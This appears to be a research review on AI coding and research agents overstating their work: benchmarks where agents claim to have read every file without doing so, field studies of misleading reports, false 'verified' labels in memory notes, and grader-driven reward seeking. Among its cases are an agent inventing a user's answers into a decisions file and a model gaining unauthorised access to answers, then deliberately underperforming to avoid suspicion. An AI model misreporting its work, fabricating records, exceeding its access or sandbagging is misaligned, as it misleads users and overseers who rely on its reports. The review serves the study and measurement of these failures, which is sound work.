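Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to exaggerate. For the proprietary models, even the largest set of files fills 76% of the smallest context window, so lack of room doesn't explain why they left files unread.

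A program determines from the transcript which files each agent saw. It counts a file as touched if a tool result included at least one line found in no other file. This rule is lenient because a single line from a search is enough and reads by subagents count. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In another run that touched every file, GPT-5.6-sol saw 57% of the lines in the proofs and reported having read all 240 files, which the benchmark does not treat as an overclaim.

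The rule is stricter in another way, since a claim to have read everything is false if the agent missed one file out of 519. But near misses don't explain the results, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In the most extreme example Smyth and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported reading all 240 in full.

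In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of touched files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, and in another 27.5% it made no such claim but didn't mention the untouched files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading (80.4% in total). In the remaining 19.6%, the agent disclosed the gap. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote in one brief that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

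An omission can consist entirely of true statements. GPT-5.6-terra reported in one release check that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which it had, but it never opened 85 of them. Models differ a great deal in which kind of misleading report they produce:

| Model | Runs with untouched files | Explicit false claim | Omission | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
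| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
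| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 had by far the lowest share of explicit false claims, but it didn't mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete runs. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or explicitly claimed a complete review.

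Someone reading a brief needs to know how often an agent's claim to have read everything is true. Agents made this claim falsely in 409 runs and opened every file in 366. Even if they made the claim in all 366, only 47% of the claims (366 of 775) would be true. On these tasks, then, a reader should put the chance that the claim is true at no more than about even.

The judging model seems consistent. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but they don't affect the more error-prone part of the measurement, which is whether the agent opened the files.

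### What the unread files cost

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The false claim doesn't cause the misses, since agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, 76.8%. Detection depends on whether the agent saw the evidence. Agents reported a defect in 83.2% of cases when they had read all the relevant lines, and in 1.8% when they hadn't. When an agent discloses a gap, the reader can have someone read the rest, but a reader who believes the review was complete has no reason to.

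The 32.4% also shows that opening a file can be weak evidence that an agent checked its contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. Some runs approved it and restated the faulty step in its correct form, as in the standard argument. They also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that lacked one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. If so, the agent read the right file but did nothing that could have shown the claim to be false.

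Giving part of the work to subagents improves coverage. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs on six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
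| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty, because a larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading. But the two groups of incomplete reviews aren't directly comparable. Delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the ones still incomplete may have been the hardest to report accurately, for instance because a few files had been missed between subagents. With subagents, a user would have received about a third fewer misleading briefs, but would have been less likely to find out when a brief was incomplete.

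All of these rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

### Reports from everyday use

Transluce looked for misleading reports in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. A language model read each transcript and judged whether the agent had at any point described its work as better, more complete or more verified than the evidence supported. It flagged 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own.

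Severe cases were much rarer, at 1.8% and 0.1%. A misleading statement counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or was flagrant, such as an invented test result. The researchers then had a second model generate arguments against each severe verdict, and used the disagreements to refine the instructions. They did not do this for the less serious cases, which make up nearly all of the 34.7%.

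Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118, and in 22.58% of these the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. That is about 3,640 episodes, so even if no two occurred in the same session, at most 18% of sessions contained such an episode. The true number of false reports could be far higher, because the method can't detect any that the developer believed or fixed without comment.

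Tang and colleagues also report that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. It did not necessarily become more common, because the overall rate of episodes fell. The rise is not statistically significant when they analyse code-editor sessions and command-line sessions separately. Misreporting makes up 26.7% of the episodes in command-line sessions and 20.4% in code editors, so some of the trend may reflect the growing use of command-line agents.

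The figures are similar for scientific work. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests each, taken from users of a scientific AI service, and used three language models to judge the 1,602 runs. In 31.4% of their assessments, the judges tagged the run for overclaiming, which meant that the final answer overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. They applied this tag more often than any other failure tag. The rates for individual models ranged from 6.4% to 68.2%.

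### Why the rates differ so widely

The published rates run from below 1% to above 80%, but they measure different things.

| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Brief hides or denies that some files are unread | 80.4% of incomplete reviews |
| Transluce, public sessions | Any misleading statement about the work | 34.7% of sessions |
| Transluce, public sessions | The same, if flagrant or with serious consequences | 1.8% of sessions |
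| Brueckner and colleagues | Final answer overstates quality, completeness or certainty | 31.4% of assessments |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work that a developer objected to | 22.58% of objections |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the denominator. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% is a share of the incomplete reviews. As a share of all runs, the same misleading briefs come to 54.6%, and explicit false claims alone to 35.9%. The 35.9% is close to Transluce's 34.7%, but probably by coincidence, since Smyth and colleagues counted claims to have read every file and Transluce counted any misleading statement in a session. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also uses a narrow denominator. It reports that agents claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs on a set of simulated personal-app tasks. This measures false claims rather than false labels, because it compares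 the agent's message with the final state of the apps, not with what the agent did to check them.

The threshold matters just as much. Transluce's rate for public sessions falls by a factor of 19 when only severe misleading statements are counted. In K-Bench, at least one of the three judges tagged 54.4% of the runs as overclaiming, at least two tagged 26.9%, and all three tagged 12.9%. No human scored these runs, so nobody knows which threshold comes closest to an expert's view.

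Judges may also miss cases. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, language models that judge transcripts tend to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the task. The judge in OverclaimBench is less likely to make this mistake, because it receives a list of the files the agent touched. Transluce's judge has to find the missing check on its own in a long transcript, and Transluce notes that omissions are harder to catch than false statements.

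Overclaiming rates also vary widely by task, even for the same model. GPT-5.6-sol has the lowest rate in K-Bench, at 6.4%, but gave a misleading account in 56% of all its OverclaimBench runs. It was also one of K-Bench's three judges and graded its own work less strictly than other models' work, but this can't explain the gap. Even if it never tagged its own runs, the other two judges would have tagged only 9.6% of them on average. More likely, the gap arises because OverclaimBench sets a tedious task and checks the work file by file, while K-Bench's judges mostly assess whether an answer is more confident than its evidence allows.

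Agents often do make a check when it is easy and obvious. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) studied four coding agents working on software projects that came with test suites. In all 288 steps where the analysis could read the tool calls, the agent ran the tests before its final message. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims. Running a test suite takes one command, whereas reading 519 documents takes hundreds of calls or very long outputs, so a low rate of false "tests pass" reports wouldn't imply a low rate of false "reviewed" labels.

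### From final reports to labels in records

These studies mostly score what an agent tells its user at the end of a task. Labels in status files and memory entries are a different kind of text, and nobody seems to have measured how often they are false in a large set of real notes.

The field in *Knowing When to Stop* is a true-or-false label that software can store and pass on. The study compares two versions of a system. Agents set the field to true without a supporting check in 22 of 510 runs (4.3%) in one version and 32 of 510 (6.3%) in the other. An AI assistant that knew the overall results judged which runs lacked a check, so these counts are less certain than a program's would be. The agents were also fixing code, where running a test is routine.

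A pull request is a proposed code change with a written description that stays in the project's history. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. The description clearly didn't match the change in 406 of them (1.7%), with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Projects accepted 115 of these 406 requests. The researchers also examined 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand, and the most common type, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made.

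The 1.7% figure is rough. Gong and colleagues used a formula based partly on whether a description that mentions tests comes with a change to a test file. On a hand-labelled sample, the formula missed almost half of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. It also can't detect a false claim that the tests passed, because the code change doesn't show whether anyone ran them.

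The third piece of evidence is a single case from Transluce's sessions. An agent was supposed to interview a user and save the answers in a file of decisions that later agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an empty answer. The agent made up an answer to each question, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved the file to the project. The user noticed only because they couldn't remember being asked. This case shows that an agent can put an invented source into a record, but not how often it happens.

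Applying the rates for final reports to stored labels assumes that agents write both in the same way. The same model produces them, often from the same context, but a final message answers someone who has just asked for the work, while a header may change as a side effect of another edit. It also assumes that the units match. A final report can contain dozens of statements, and one false statement is enough to make it misleading, so the rate per label should be lower than the rate per report. But a report has room for a qualification, such as Claude Opus 5's account of the proofs it hadn't read. An agent that would have admitted a gap in prose may set a true-or-false field to true because the field has no room to explain.

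False labels could be more common among the labels in old notes than among newly written ones. The studies count false statements when agents make them, but a reader sees whatever is still in the file. A user can object to a final report within minutes, as the developers in Tang and colleagues' data did, whereas a false label in a note that nobody rereads can stay for months, and other agents may copy it.

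To measure directly how often "verified" is false, researchers would sample labels from real notes, find the session in which the agent wrote each one, and search that session's transcript for a check that meets the four conditions. They would have to save transcripts from the start, before tools like Claude Code delete them.

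## How a label is written without a check

The causes of false labels are partly guesswork, because nobody seems to have traced the labels in real notes back to the sessions that produced them. Experiments on related tasks, reports from people who run agents, and arguments about how models work suggest at least six causes, several of which could produce the same header.

| Route | How it could produce the billing header | Support |
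|---|---|---|
| A template has a status field | The agent fills in "Status" because the line is there | Experiment on similar forms |
| An edit renews the date | The agent fixes a heading and updates the date along with it | Argument |
| The agent imitates an old header | Earlier notes begin with "Status: CURRENT", so this one does too | Field report, plus experiments on other kinds of stored records |
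| A summary drops a caveat | "Probably XML, not confirmed" becomes "XML" | Experiments |
| Repetition adds standing | Three notes say XML, but two are copies of the first | Field report, plus experiments with mixed results |
| Training rewards the appearance of success | A grader gives higher scores to work that ends in "verified" | Argument, plus an experiment on a related behaviour |

### A field that has to contain something

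*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do with a form when they have no evidence for the answers. In one set of inputs, social media posts came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, so any description of what people thought had to be invented. The models were told to describe the public reaction in one of three formats: a few sentences of prose, a form in which every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, or a form whose required fields accepted neither.

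| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | In a form with a way out | In a form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always wrote in prose that it had no replies to work from, but it made up a reaction every time the form gave it no way to report this. Opus and Haiku have low figures in the last column because they usually refused to fill in the form, and a refusal would crash a program that expects a completed form.

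The kind of field also matters. In a second set of inputs, support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 chose the customer's mood from a fixed list in all 20 cases. It never invented a customer quotation, because it could write in the free-text field that none was available. "Status: CURRENT" is usually chosen from a fixed list too, so an agent may select it without checking, even if it would admit in a sentence that it hadn't checked.

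Adding "not checked" to the list would probably help with some models. But Usman also ran five open-weight models with software that restricted their output to valid entries, including "insufficient evidence". In 203 trials, the models never chose that entry for any of the three fields that described the reaction.

The models in this experiment couldn't get the missing evidence, but an agent filling in a status field can open the gateway configuration. A required field might prompt it to look. *PhantomFill* doesn't test that, so it supports the template route only for cases where the agent doesn't or can't check.

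### A date that moves with the text

The billing agent updated the "last verified" date while editing a heading, plausibly because documents usually show the date of their latest revision. An October date above text edited in November therefore looks like an oversight. If the header has only one date, the agent can't update it to reflect the edit without also changing the claim about when the record was verified.

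No published experiment seems to have tested this argument. A simple test would be to give an agent a note with a month-old "last verified" line, ask it to fix a heading, and see whether it also changes the date.

A date can get into a record without any support from the source, though the nearest evidence concerns dates of events rather than dates of checks. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) ran mem0, a product that extracts facts from conversations and stores them, on 15 short texts. One of them began "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access", and mem0 stored that Alice had been promoted in late July or early August 2026. A model-based check flagged 8 of the 13 stored memories for content that the source lacked. Five of these had only turned a word like "yesterday" into a calendar date, but two had added a date to a source that mentioned no time.

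### Files that serve as their own templates

An agent that reads a status file before adding to it has the previous entries in its context, and models tend to continue in the style of what they have just read. If the last ten entries begin with "Status: CURRENT", the eleventh probably will too.

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a field report on this problem, written by one of the AI agents at a two-person Japanese calligraphy business. The business runs about a dozen agents in specialist roles, such as site engineering and customer relations. Each role loads a state file at the start of every session and updates it at the end. The files kept growing, and rules telling the agents to write less had no effect. The person in charge concluded that the agents were "mimicking what they are seeing", using each long entry as a model for the next.

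The business then measured how much of this text its agents were loading. Nine roles read their entire state files, which ranged from 9 to 122 KB, at every session. Three other roles had switched to nearly empty files and loaded 2 to 3 KB. The first scan missed the largest file because it was in an unusual folder. That file is about five times as long as the part of the memory index that Claude Code loads.

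In the session when one role emptied its state file, the agent repeated an outdated banner from the old file as fact three times, and each time the error was corrected only by checking the source. Another role cut its state file to 2 KB, but its status file, which also loads at startup, had meanwhile grown into a 66 KB journal that referred to 144 past sessions. A third role's status file had turned into a log of the agent's mistakes over some twenty sessions. The person in charge had noticed that this agent was hesitant and defensive, and the report suggests that the cause was reading the log at the start of every session.

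The report acknowledges that "file size measures exposure, not damage," and the business ran no controlled experiment on harm. The account of the banner comes from a note in the role's own state file, the kind of record whose reliability is in question. The incident also shows an agent repeating old text in its answers, not copying an old label onto a new record. The migrating journal is better evidence of imitation, but it is a single case, and the agent may have moved its notes because it still needed somewhere to keep them.

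The report also suggests that closing entries are worse than others because the agent writes them when its context is nearly full, often past 300,000 tokens. It calls this only a working theory, because the agent also knows the most about the session at that point.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) finds in controlled experiments that agents tend to follow the records they retrieve, including the errors in them, though the experiments did not cover labels. It compared a driving agent that stored its own past solutions with a version that stored the correct solution each time. The agent that stored its own solutions did worse from early on, under every storage rule tested.

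*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can outlast the record that contained it. An agent follows a faulty rule from its memory, the harness logs what it did, and the agent later derives a new rule with the same fault from the log. Deleting the first rule then leaves the fault in the second. In seven of nine comparisons, agents that stored both their logs and the rules they inferred from them did worse on new tasks than agents that stored only the logs. Wang and colleagues also found that faulty old rules and faulty new ones were associated, but this doesn't prove that one led to the other, since the same model may make the same mistake twice.

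### Claims that outlive their caveats

Agents and memory products condense old notes to save space, and a caveat is easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without it. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can lose its sources and still do well on the usual tests, which check only whether the fact is there. No later step can recover what the summary left out. Only 87 of the 435 works in their survey deal with validating records.

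Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave hedged remarks to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Both rewrote every remark as a statement of fact. A store that saved the original wording kept the hedges, so the loss came from the rewriting. Both products used the same model to extract facts, and a different model might keep more of the hedges. *Silence Is Endorsement* also reports that memory compression often drops the label marking a claim as unverified.

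How much this contributes to bad records depends on the material. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon classified memories that would mislead a later reader. Of the 20 such memories from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification, compared with 2 of the 29 from real business email. The other 27 from email were wrong, invented or inferred. For instance, someone emailed Lynn and Steve to ask whether the logistics department could build a report, and the model stored that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. The exact shares are uncertain because Kwon alone labelled the email memories, and a second blind pass agreed with the first on 28 of 40 items.

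A caveat is more likely to survive compression if it has its own field. For *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions, with the caveat either in a labelled field or in brackets, and had models compress sets of eight notes to 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 30.3% of the caveats in fields and 14.4% of those in brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. This is a good reason to put "unconfirmed" in a field. The same effect would presumably also help a false "verified" in the header survive when an honest caveat in the text below is dropped, though Kwon didn't test this.

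A source label can be present but wrong or incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examines memories that cite parts of the history they came from. Some of these citations didn't fully support the memory. In nearly 60% of those cases, support did exist elsewhere in the earlier history, so the claim was sound but its label pointed to the wrong place or to only part of the evidence.

Once the source is gone, later steps can't correct the claim. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), also by Kwon, a model carried a running total from one memory to the next without the figures used to calculate it. In the longest chains, one planted error made an average of 7.3 of the 8 later steps wrong with a Llama model and 7.0 with Claude Sonnet. Chains without a planted error had no wrong steps.

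One independent researcher ran nearly all of these experiments, mostly on small, constructed examples. In a separate test of several memory systems, *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found that questions depending on badly written memories failed 24% of the time, compared with 2% for cleanly written ones. The systems also differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

### Guesses that gain standing

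Patdolitse complained that an agent's guesses looked just like confirmed facts, and later added source labels to a store of about 400 entries. According to the forum thread *How do you stop an AI's guess from quietly becoming "fact"*, 385 came from agents and 15 had no known source. None had a recorded confirmation from a person or a test, partly because the labelling was new. Any of these entries can be copied into other notes, and each copy looks like further support for the claim.

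Suppose that each independent check that finds XML triples the odds that the service returns XML. Starting from even odds, three such checks raise the probability to 96%, but one check and two copies of its result raise it only to 75%. A reader who sees three matching notes can't tell whether they record three checks or one check copied twice. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) argues that a claim repeated often enough gets mistaken for one supported by evidence, and that a stronger model wouldn't prevent this.

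*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for deciding which claims to admit to a store shared by six agents. Agents could read a belief from the store, restate it and submit it again. When the agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a majority vote over the sources the agents cited admitted every false claim. A stricter rule merged near-duplicates and then required two separate sources. Across four models, it admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones, because true claims also spread by copying.

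A separate agent, running on the same model as the other six, then answered questions using only the store. When nothing in the store contradicted a false belief, the agent repeated it in 97% to 99% of cases. This is unsurprising given that the store was its only source. The result shows how much the agent's answers depend on what gets into the store, but it does not show that repetition makes a claim more convincing.

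In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four small models five simulated news feeds in a row, with one statement appearing in all five, and then asked the models to rate that statement and three new ones. All the models except GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as truer than new ones. Two of those three also rated repeated statements higher in other respects, such as importance. For one of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that repetition raised ratings in general rather than the truth rating in particular. Repetition therefore seems to be a clear problem for software that counts matching records, but a less certain one for models that read them.

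A single success can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a user's repositories with more than 100 stars. There were none. The model that wrote lessons for later tasks could see this answer, and it stored the advice to reply "N/A" if no repository qualified. In three similar tasks, some repositories did qualify, but agents that retrieved the lesson replied "N/A" in all 24 attempts. The advice was correct as worded and came from a task marked as solved, but it contained no tested way to find out whether any repository qualified. A later version of the system stored instructions to sort the repositories by stars and verify the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. That version both hid the answer from the model that wrote the lessons and filtered out lucky successes, so it isn't clear which change helped.

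### What training rewards

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A grader that reads only the final report can't distinguish a "verified" that follows a check from one that doesn't. The check takes extra steps and may reveal a problem that lowers the score. Training would then favour the unchecked label whenever the expected penalty for getting caught is smaller than the expected loss from checking. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

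Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide evidence for part of this argument. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They then trained copies of each on invented documents about what graders reward. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set the reverse was true. They then gave the models a coding task that could only be finished by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

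The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case closer to record-keeping, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

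The promise experiment didn't involve notes or labels, and models that have had safety training may behave differently, so applying its findings to "last verified" lines is an inference. The result for honesty-rewarding graders is encouraging, because if models follow what they think the grader rewards, graders that compare each label with the transcript might teach them to write accurate labels.

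### Doctors' notes

People also record checks they didn't make. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) measured this directly by comparing emergency physicians' notes with what observers saw and heard them do. Between 2016 and 2018, the observers followed trainee physicians in two teaching hospitals, audio-recorded their conversations with patients and wrote down each step of the physical examinations. The physicians thought the study was about how they spent their time. Three of the twelve withdrew after learning its real purpose, which left nine physicians and 180 patient visits.

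In the review of systems, a physician asks about symptoms in up to 14 areas of the body, such as the heart or the skin. The notes listed 1,961 areas as reviewed, and the recordings confirmed 755 of them (38.5%). For the physical examination, the notes had 1,429 entries that described something observable, and the observers confirmed 760 of them (53.2%).

Part of the first result comes from physicians writing that all other systems were negative. This statement appeared in 97 of 177 notes, and Berdahl and colleagues counted it as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without these blanket statements, the share of confirmed areas rises to 54.2%. "Status: CURRENT" at the top of a long project note is a similar blanket statement because it covers every sentence below it.

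The conditions resemble those of agents in other ways. American rules had tied payment to documentation since 1995, so a fuller note could earn more, and electronic records made it easy to insert ready-made text. These parallels make it more plausible that templates and rewards lead agents to write labels without checking, but the study can't confirm either explanation because it didn't measure how templates or payment affected accuracy. In both settings, finding the false entries required a separate record of what happened. For agents, that record is the transcript, which takes less effort to produce and is more complete than the notes of observers, who may have missed questions or examinations when they weren't in the room.

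The comparison with physicians is weaker for which checks get skipped. When patients had abdominal or urinary complaints, only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region lacked support, against 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The physicians mostly did the examinations that mattered for the complaint and recorded the others without doing them. There is no evidence that agents are as selective, and those that falsely claimed a complete review in OverclaimBench missed more than half of the planted defects. A physician may also notice something relevant about a patient without a visible examination, but an agent that never opened the gateway configuration in a session has no similar way of knowing its contents.

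## How models act on dates and labels they read

A label, true or false, matters only if it affects what the reader does. The usual argument for labelling records is that readers will notice the labels, check the records whose labels give reason for doubt, and act on what they find. By this argument, if the billing note had an accurate header such as "last checked 29 October", an agent reading it in December would open the gateway configuration, find JSON and write the right code. Researchers have tested every part of this argument, though on different tasks. Models usually act well on what they find when they check, but a date alone seldom leads them to make the right check.

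### Noticing that time has passed

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models account for the time since they last looked something up. They built 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, ranging from published regulations to stock prices. Typically, an assistant looks something up and the user later asks about it again. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the assistant should make a new tool call or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions with clear agreement.

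A model's score is the average of two rates: how often it made a call when people wanted one, and how often it held back when they didn't. Guessing therefore scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

Most models made more new calls when they could see timestamps, both where people wanted a call and where they didn't. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may treat the number of messages as a sign of age.

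A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with examples of when to call a tool helped two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Training on part of the data produced large gains in small open models, which suggests the weakness is fixable. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Six memories and two checks

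An agent with a long list of notes can't check them all, so it also has to choose well which ones to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, the August 2026 experiment with the archived record of day 31, tests this choice. In it, Kazuki Nakayashiki has a model manage growth for an invented software company. The model inherits six one-line memories, each with a date and a link to an archived source record. According to one memory, discounts brought in 31% more new accounts but cut renewals by 12 points, and should not be repeated.

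On day 76, the agent can open the source records of two memories. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices for the second time, and the agent has to choose one of five actions, including a discount. In half the episodes (single runs of the scenario), a record from day 68 withdraws the warning because the drop in renewals was an analysis error, and approves discounts as a response to price competition. Only an agent that opens the source of the discount memory sees this correction.

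The first run used Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models opened the source of the discount memory in 20.1% of episodes, compared with 33.3% if they had picked two memories at random. When the memory reported the benefits of discounts without the warning, they opened the source in 66.9% of episodes. The warning seems to have made the matter look settled.

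Agents still followed the warning in 116 of 150 episodes (77.3%) where the later record had withdrawn it. The rate was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a scenario about choosing a supplier. Nakayashiki then kept the number of checks at two but had the software use one of them on the discount memory, regardless of what the agent had asked for. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 of 150. On ten other models, the same change raised correct decisions from 92 to 247 of 250.

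Another run tested whether opening any extra record would have had this effect. When the software opened an unrelated record, agents made 35 correct decisions out of 150, compared with 24 when they chose for themselves what to open and 145 when the software opened the right record. In the first run, agents decided correctly in all 32 episodes where they chose to open the discount record, which contained the correction, and in only 2 of the other 118.

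Spending the checks elsewhere may have been reasonable. When the warning still held, agents decided correctly in 149 of 150 episodes without help. If one warning in ten had gone stale, agents making their own choices would be right about 92% of the time, compared with more than 99% if the software always opened the right record. If one in a hundred had gone stale, they would be right nearly 99% of the time. The experiment doesn't measure how often warnings go stale in practice. It also stops agents from making further checks on day 79, when the new price cut makes a discount tempting. No agent in these episodes had planned a discount on day 76.

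The number of checks matters a great deal, as a later run with the same six memories shows.

| Checks allowed | Agent opened the discount record | Rate if it chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

With four checks, agents opened the discount record more often than expected by chance, so they apparently gave it a low priority rather than avoiding it. Models differed widely in the first run, where Sonnet 5 opened the record in about three quarters of the relevant episodes and Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 never did. But Haiku 4.5 opened the equivalent record every time in one version of the supplier scenario, so a model's behavior with one set of notes may not carry over to another.

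### A newer date and a rule for using it

If the problem is that the warning looks settled, showing that its source has changed might help. In a further experiment, Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory, so the discount memory showed day 31 for the note and day 68 for the source. Two other memories also had newer source records, but these only confirmed the memories.

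Agents opened the discount record in 15.3% of episodes with the dates and in 19.3% without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −11.3 to +3.3 percentage points, which rules out a large benefit but not a small benefit or a moderate harm. The result was inconclusive by the criteria set in advance.

Agents did respond to the dates. The share that opened a memory about simpler signup forms rose from 61.3% without the dates to 77.3% with them. That memory had the widest gap between its own date and its source's, at 54 days, compared with 37 for the discount memory. Agents may have been drawn to the widest gap, though they already favoured this memory when no dates were shown. The dates showed that three sources had changed, but not which change mattered. The prompt may also have weakened the effect, because agents read in it that the archive would return the original record.

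Nakayashiki got much better results by instructing agents, in one sentence, to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the available actions. In the test, three of the six memories contained a warning, and one of those warnings was out of date. The instruction did not identify the outdated one.

| Added to the prompt | Opened the outdated memory's source, one check | Two checks |
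|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Dates of the latest source records | 2.7% | Not tested |
| A rule to prefer the oldest memories | 0.3% | Not tested |
| A rule to prefer memories that state a limit | 43.7% | 99.7% |
| Dates, and a rule to prefer limits with a newer source record | 98.7% | 99.7% |

With two checks, the rule about limits raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. The one-check case is a harder test, because an agent that followed the rule and picked among the three warnings at random would choose the outdated one 33% of the time. The six models averaged 43.7%, somewhat better than chance, but two of them did worse than chance.

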